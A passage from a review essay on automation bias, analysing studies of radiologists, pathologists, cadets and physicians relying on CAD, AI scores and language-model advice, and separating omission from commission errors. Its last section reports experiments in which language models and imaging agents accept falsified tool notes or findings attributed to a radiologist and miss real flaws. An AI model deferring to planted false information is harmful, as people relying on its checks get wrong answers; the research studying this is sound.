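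Anchoring on the aid's answer is a less likely cause, since the researchers told readers to examine the films as usual before looking at the marks. Readers who did so could still have searched less carefully because they knew CAD would follow, or found something suspicious and dropped it when they saw no mark. The recall decisions can't show which of these happened.

Patient Care reported a similar pattern from another CAD study. Among cancers that came to light within a year, readers found 82.7% of the marked ones unaided and 83.1% with CAD. They found 37.4% of the unmarked ones unaided and 30.1% with CAD. Most of the gap between marked and unmarked cancers therefore existed without CAD, because the cancers that software misses also tend to be hard for people to find. Readers missed about 70% of unmarked cancers with CAD and about 63% unaided, so CAD accounted for about seven percentage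 points of the misses.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the British trial to test whether its average had concealed effects in opposite directions. They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD, and a reader's ability as the share of cancers she recalled minus the share of normal cases she recalled, also without CAD. They then estimated how the chance of recalling a cancer depended on both.

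When the 44 less able readers judged the 45 easier cancers, CAD raised the chance of a recall by 1.6 percentage points. When the six most able readers judged the 15 harder cancers, most of which CAD had marked incorrectly, it lowered the chance by 14.5 points. Multiplying these changes by the number of decisions in each group gives about 32 extra recalls and 13 lost ones. These changes could easily disappear in an average over 3,000 decisions about cancers.

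A reader who would have missed a hard cancer anyway has little room to do worse when CAD misses it too, so only the ablest readers could do much worse. The result therefore doesn't mean that able readers are more prone to automation bias.

The way the six readers were selected could also explain part of the 14.5-point fall. Povyakalo and colleagues chose them by their unaided results, and readers who had been lucky in that session would tend to do worse in the other. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, because readers with higher ability scores had not recalled significantly more cancers. Selecting the harder cancers by unaided results should have had the opposite effect, since readers who missed a cancer by bad luck would tend to find it in the other session. But the researchers also drew the boundaries between the groups after seeing their estimates, so the result needs to be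 confirmed in a new sample.

### Ten screening readers with a current system

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of AI misses and AI false alarms separately and tracked readers' eye movements. Ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI as a control, then judged the same mammograms with AI six weeks later. The software scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and displayed those that scored 10 or more.

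The researchers chose the cases so that the software missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 normal cases. The table gives the readers' median error rates on these 28 cases, calculated from the published sensitivity (the share of cancers recalled) and specificity (the share of normal cases not recalled).

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, where the AI missed them too | 29% | 61% |
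| Normal cases recalled, where the AI gave false prompts | 79% | 61% |

Readers' misses more than doubled with AI, while their false recalls fell. The two error rates with AI were the same, so a study without a control might have concluded that the software's misses and false alarms did equal harm. The false prompts were on mammograms that had already looked suspicious to most readers, so many of the 61% who recalled them can't have been following the AI.

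Readers could have made more omission errors and fewer commission errors with AI because they became less willing to recall anyone in the second session, although the results look like a dissociation in AI's effects on the two kinds of error. If the suspiciousness of cases follows a normal curve, the increase in missed cancers corresponds to raising the recall threshold by about 0.8 standard deviations, and the fall in false recalls to raising it by about 0.5. Those shifts are fairly close, given only ten readers and 14 cases of each kind.

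The readers may have raised their threshold for several reasons. They always read with AI second, so they may have changed their approach after the first session regardless of the software. The scores may also have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a normal case with three prompts, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall in this case without AI, and only two did with it. A mark draws attention to a region, but a low score beside it suggests that the region is probably harmless, so a reader who dismisses it may be following the software's advice.

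*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports the same overall change in a larger set of 379 cancers and 379 normal cases. With AI, radiologists' sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. They missed 23 more cancers but recalled 71 fewer healthy patients. The researchers had set the AI to perform like radiologists in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, but half of these cases were cancers. Without AI, radiologists recalled far more of the normal cases than radiologists had when the same mammograms were first screened. The AI may therefore have moved them back towards their usual threshold for recall. The published totals don't separate cases the AI got right from those it got wrong, so they don't show how many of the additional misses followed AI misses.

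Taib's data could help test the threshold explanation. If readers had only become less willing to recall, they should also have recalled fewer of the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly, except where the marks offset that reluctance. Normal cases without prompts would give the clearest comparison, but the set contained only six.

### What the readers' eyes did

If reduced attention causes automation bias, readers should look less when the AI misses a cancer. Taib and colleagues found some sign of this. On those cases, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the researchers concluded that readers missed cancers because they put less effort into searching.

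Fixations fell by only 6%, which seems too small to explain the increase in missed cancers. Suppose each fixation has the same small chance *k* of revealing the cancer, so the chance of missing it after *n* fixations is about exp(−*kn*). A miss rate of 29% gives *kn* = 1.24. If the reading time stays the same and *n* falls by 6%, the miss rate rises only to 31%. For it to reach 61%, *n* would have to fall by 60%.

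The overall fixation rate may hide a larger change at the unmarked cancer. Readers could have fixated at almost the same rate but looked less at that cancer, or spent less time on the whole image. These fixations lasted about half a second each, so they filled only about a quarter of the reading time, which suggests that the count omits many briefer looks. To test the attentional account properly, researchers would need to know how often readers fixated each missed cancer with and without AI. Readers who fixated a cancer equally often in both sessions but recalled the patient less often with AI must have failed to take it in or judged it differently.

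Another eye-tracking experiment suggests that AI can shift attention in this way. In the study, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without an AI system (Hall, 2025). With AI, they looked longer at regions with lesions, but their sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change significantly. HealthManagement's *Sharper Screening* (2025) adds that they spent less time on the rest of the breast, although they covered as much of the image overall. A cancer that the software leaves unmarked would lie in the area that gets less time. Readers could have missed more of these cancers without a change in average sensitivity if they also found more of the marked ones.

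Fixations by Taib's readers on the cases with false prompts were also slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56, according to the published abstract. (AuntMinnie attributes this change to the cases with AI misses, but the researchers' comments, which Hall quotes, agree with the abstract.) The researchers interpret the shorter fixations as a quicker, more superficial review of the prompts. If they are right, the readers dismissed false prompts correctly while checking them less thoroughly, so a low error rate doesn't establish careful checking.

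Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers concentrate on reducing AI misses because readers can dismiss false prompts. That may be right for systems that display scores, but a system that misses fewer cancers will usually mark more normal tissue. Readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none. After enough false prompts, they might also start to ignore correct ones, as the drone pilots did with their alarms.

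The experiment can't show how often AI causes these errors in practice, because its software was wrong far more often than a clinical system should be. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, for example, AI missed only 8 of 95 cancers. Taib's readers also had little previous experience of AI, so they can't have learned to search unmarked images less after months of finding nothing in them. Some of the effect must therefore have come from what they expected of the software or how they used it that day.

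### Suggestions that were too high or too low

In an earlier experiment, Dratsch and colleagues used a display that always gave a suggestion (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The details here come from Sánchez's review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, making all of the first ten correct and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

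| Experience | Rated correctly, suggestion correct | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% is the difference between radiologists' performance with correct suggestions and with wrong ones, so it combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Separating the two effects would require a group of radiologists working without suggestions.

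These percentages also combine suggestions that were too high with suggestions that were too low, and the explanations make different predictions about each. Anchoring should pull ratings about equally in either direction. Caution should make radiologists more willing to accept a category that is too high, which leads to an unnecessary test, than one that is too low, which may lead to a missed cancer. Deference to authority could have a stronger effect in either direction, depending on whether radiologists think the software is better at finding cancers or at ruling them out.

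A fair comparison would need wrong suggestions that are too high and too low by the same amount, on mammograms that unaided radiologists find equally hard. At the bottom of the scale, a wrong suggestion can only be too high, and at the top it can only be too low. Unless researchers match the cases, a difference between the two directions could come from the images rather than the advice.

Deference to authority could explain the effect of experience, as it could explain the effect of familiarity in the icing study. Anchoring could also explain it, because someone who is unsure of her own reading will adjust less from a suggestion. Experience may also help people check, in which case skipped checks would explain the effect too.

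Sánchez also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that tests authority more directly, because it compares AI with another source, which the flight task did not. Physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. This suggests that commission errors of this kind don't depend on any special respect for machines. Authority in general could still explain them, because physicians might respect both sources. Adding advice from a source with no claim to expertise, such as a first-year student, would show how much the label matters.

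### Estimates that move towards the AI's

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tried to measure automation bias and anchoring in the same people. Twenty-eight trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 small images of tissue. At least two weeks later, they repeated the estimates with an AI prediction on the screen. Each time, they worked through half the images under time pressure.

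In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, the AI improved the experts' estimates overall. The study counted automation bias only when an expert had been correct alone and then gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. The rate was about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% in earlier studies from other medical fields. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

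The design's use of the experts' own earlier answers as a control is a strength because it excludes images they had already got wrong without AI. But people who judge the same image twice often give different answers. Even without AI, some experts might have abandoned a correct estimate the second time, and occasionally the new estimate would have fallen near the AI's by chance. A second unaided session would show how often this happens.

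Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring with a statistical model that treats an expert's final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had nearly as much weight as the expert's, and its weight increased under time pressure. The researchers interpret this as a moderate anchoring effect that becomes stronger when people have less time to think.

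Someone with no anchoring bias could behave in the same way. If two estimates are unbiased and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate average gives the AI a weight of

*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²),

where *s* and *a* are the typical sizes of the expert's errors and the AI's. If the expert is typically wrong by 15 percentage points and the AI by 10, the best weight for the AI is 225/325, or 69%. If time pressure raises the expert's errors to 20 points, the best weight rises to 80%. Giving more weight to the AI in a hurry can therefore be sensible, and Rosbach and colleagues themselves cite the view that a weight of 50% is generally rational for independent, well-intentioned advice.

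The model may also understate the weight that experts gave their own judgement. It uses estimates they made at least two weeks earlier, but they were presumably forming new ones as they looked at the screen. If the two differed, the model would count some reliance on the new estimate as neglect of the old one.

Rosbach and colleagues found that wrong advice changed experts' answers, and more so when the experts were rushed. But the researchers did not vary whether experts saw the AI's number before or after forming an estimate, so the cause could be anchoring, deference or ordinary averaging.

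*Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* has a similar difficulty separating automation bias from anchoring. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and in cases with deliberately discordant AI advice, automation bias occurred in 36.1% and anchoring in 33.9%. Adding a visual explanation of the AI's output roughly halved both rates. Because the rates were so close and fell by about the same proportion, the two measures may be counting mostly the same decisions.

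### When the design allows only commission errors

The pathology software always gave a number, so the experts could not make omission errors. The same limitation affects research on military decisions.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) defines both omission and commission errors, but its task can produce only commission errors. In a survey experiment in May 2025, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Every cadet received advice, so they could follow a wrong answer or reject a right one, but could not overlook a target because the algorithm had failed to report it.

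The experiment is more informative than most about the causes of commission errors because respondents gave an answer before they saw the advice. They could not have anchored on the algorithm's answer and, if anything, anchored on their own. Skipped checks are also a less complete explanation, since respondents had already examined the target once. A change from a right answer to a wrong one therefore suggests that the error came from the weight they gave the advice, especially if they were more willing to change their answer for an algorithm than for an analyst.

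Kahn and colleagues found that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. They suggest that military education and exposure to AI may help, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets took the survey later than the public did, through a university course, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. The comparison also didn't measure how well cadets would watch a screen for hours while an algorithm reported nothing. A soldier could be good at questioning targets a system proposes but poor at noticing those it leaves out.

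### Language models and missing content

With a language model, it is harder to tell silence from advice. Suppose a physician asks for the likely causes of a patient's symptoms, and the model lists five but leaves out the right one. If she never considers the missing disease, she has made an omission error, because nothing on the screen refers to it. But a fluent list of five causes also implies that others are less likely and gives her a starting point. Reduced search, anchoring and deference could each explain why she considers no other causes.

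When the model's output confidently gives a wrong diagnosis, it usually also omits or plays down the right one. A physician who accepts the wrong diagnosis has no reason to look for another. False alerts may have had the same effect in the prescribing experiment.

Sánchez's review describes two randomised trials of language models with physicians, and neither separates omission errors from commission errors. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026), 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six clinical cases. One group could consult unmodified suggestions from a language model. For the other group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately. The trial therefore tested how physicians respond to wrong content, but not whether they notice when correct content is missing.

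The physicians could also choose when to consult the model. Anyone who didn't open the suggestions for a case couldn't be misled by them, so the average effect probably underestimates how much wrong advice harms people who read it. The training didn't prevent the effect, but because all the physicians had received it, the trial can't show whether it reduced the effect.

In the other trial, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians clinical cases with or without access to GPT-4. Physicians with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, while the model alone scored 92%. Many physicians evidently didn't benefit from correct content, which is the opposite of following bad advice. A single score can't show whether they never saw the useful parts, disagreed with them, or also accepted some of the model's mistakes.

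A trial designed to separate the errors would give physicians one of four versions of the same case:

- no model answer
- a correct answer
- an answer with a plausible wrong diagnosis added, but with the right one still on the list
- an answer with the right diagnosis removed and nothing put in its place

The third version would measure commission errors and the fourth omission errors, each by comparison with physicians who received no answer. Adding the sentence "no other causes need considering" to some of the shortened answers would show whether explicitly ruling out other causes does more harm than not mentioning them. The researchers would also need to record which parts of the answer physicians read and what other sources they opened.

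### AI systems that use other tools

Some language models respond differently to false reassurance and false alarms from automated aids. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to check code for security flaws and gave them notes from an analysis program. A false note that a safety check was present lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while a false note that one was missing never significantly lowered accuracy. In a pilot study, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) gave AI agents false findings after they had correctly answered questions about medical images. The strongest model changed its answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding was a sentence attributed to a radiologist, but in only one when it came from a tool. These experiments matter for the design of automated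 systems, but they aren't evidence about human attention. A model that receives a whole piece of code as text doesn't have to divide its time between watching a gauge and tracking a target, so its errors can't show whether people miss problems because they look less often.
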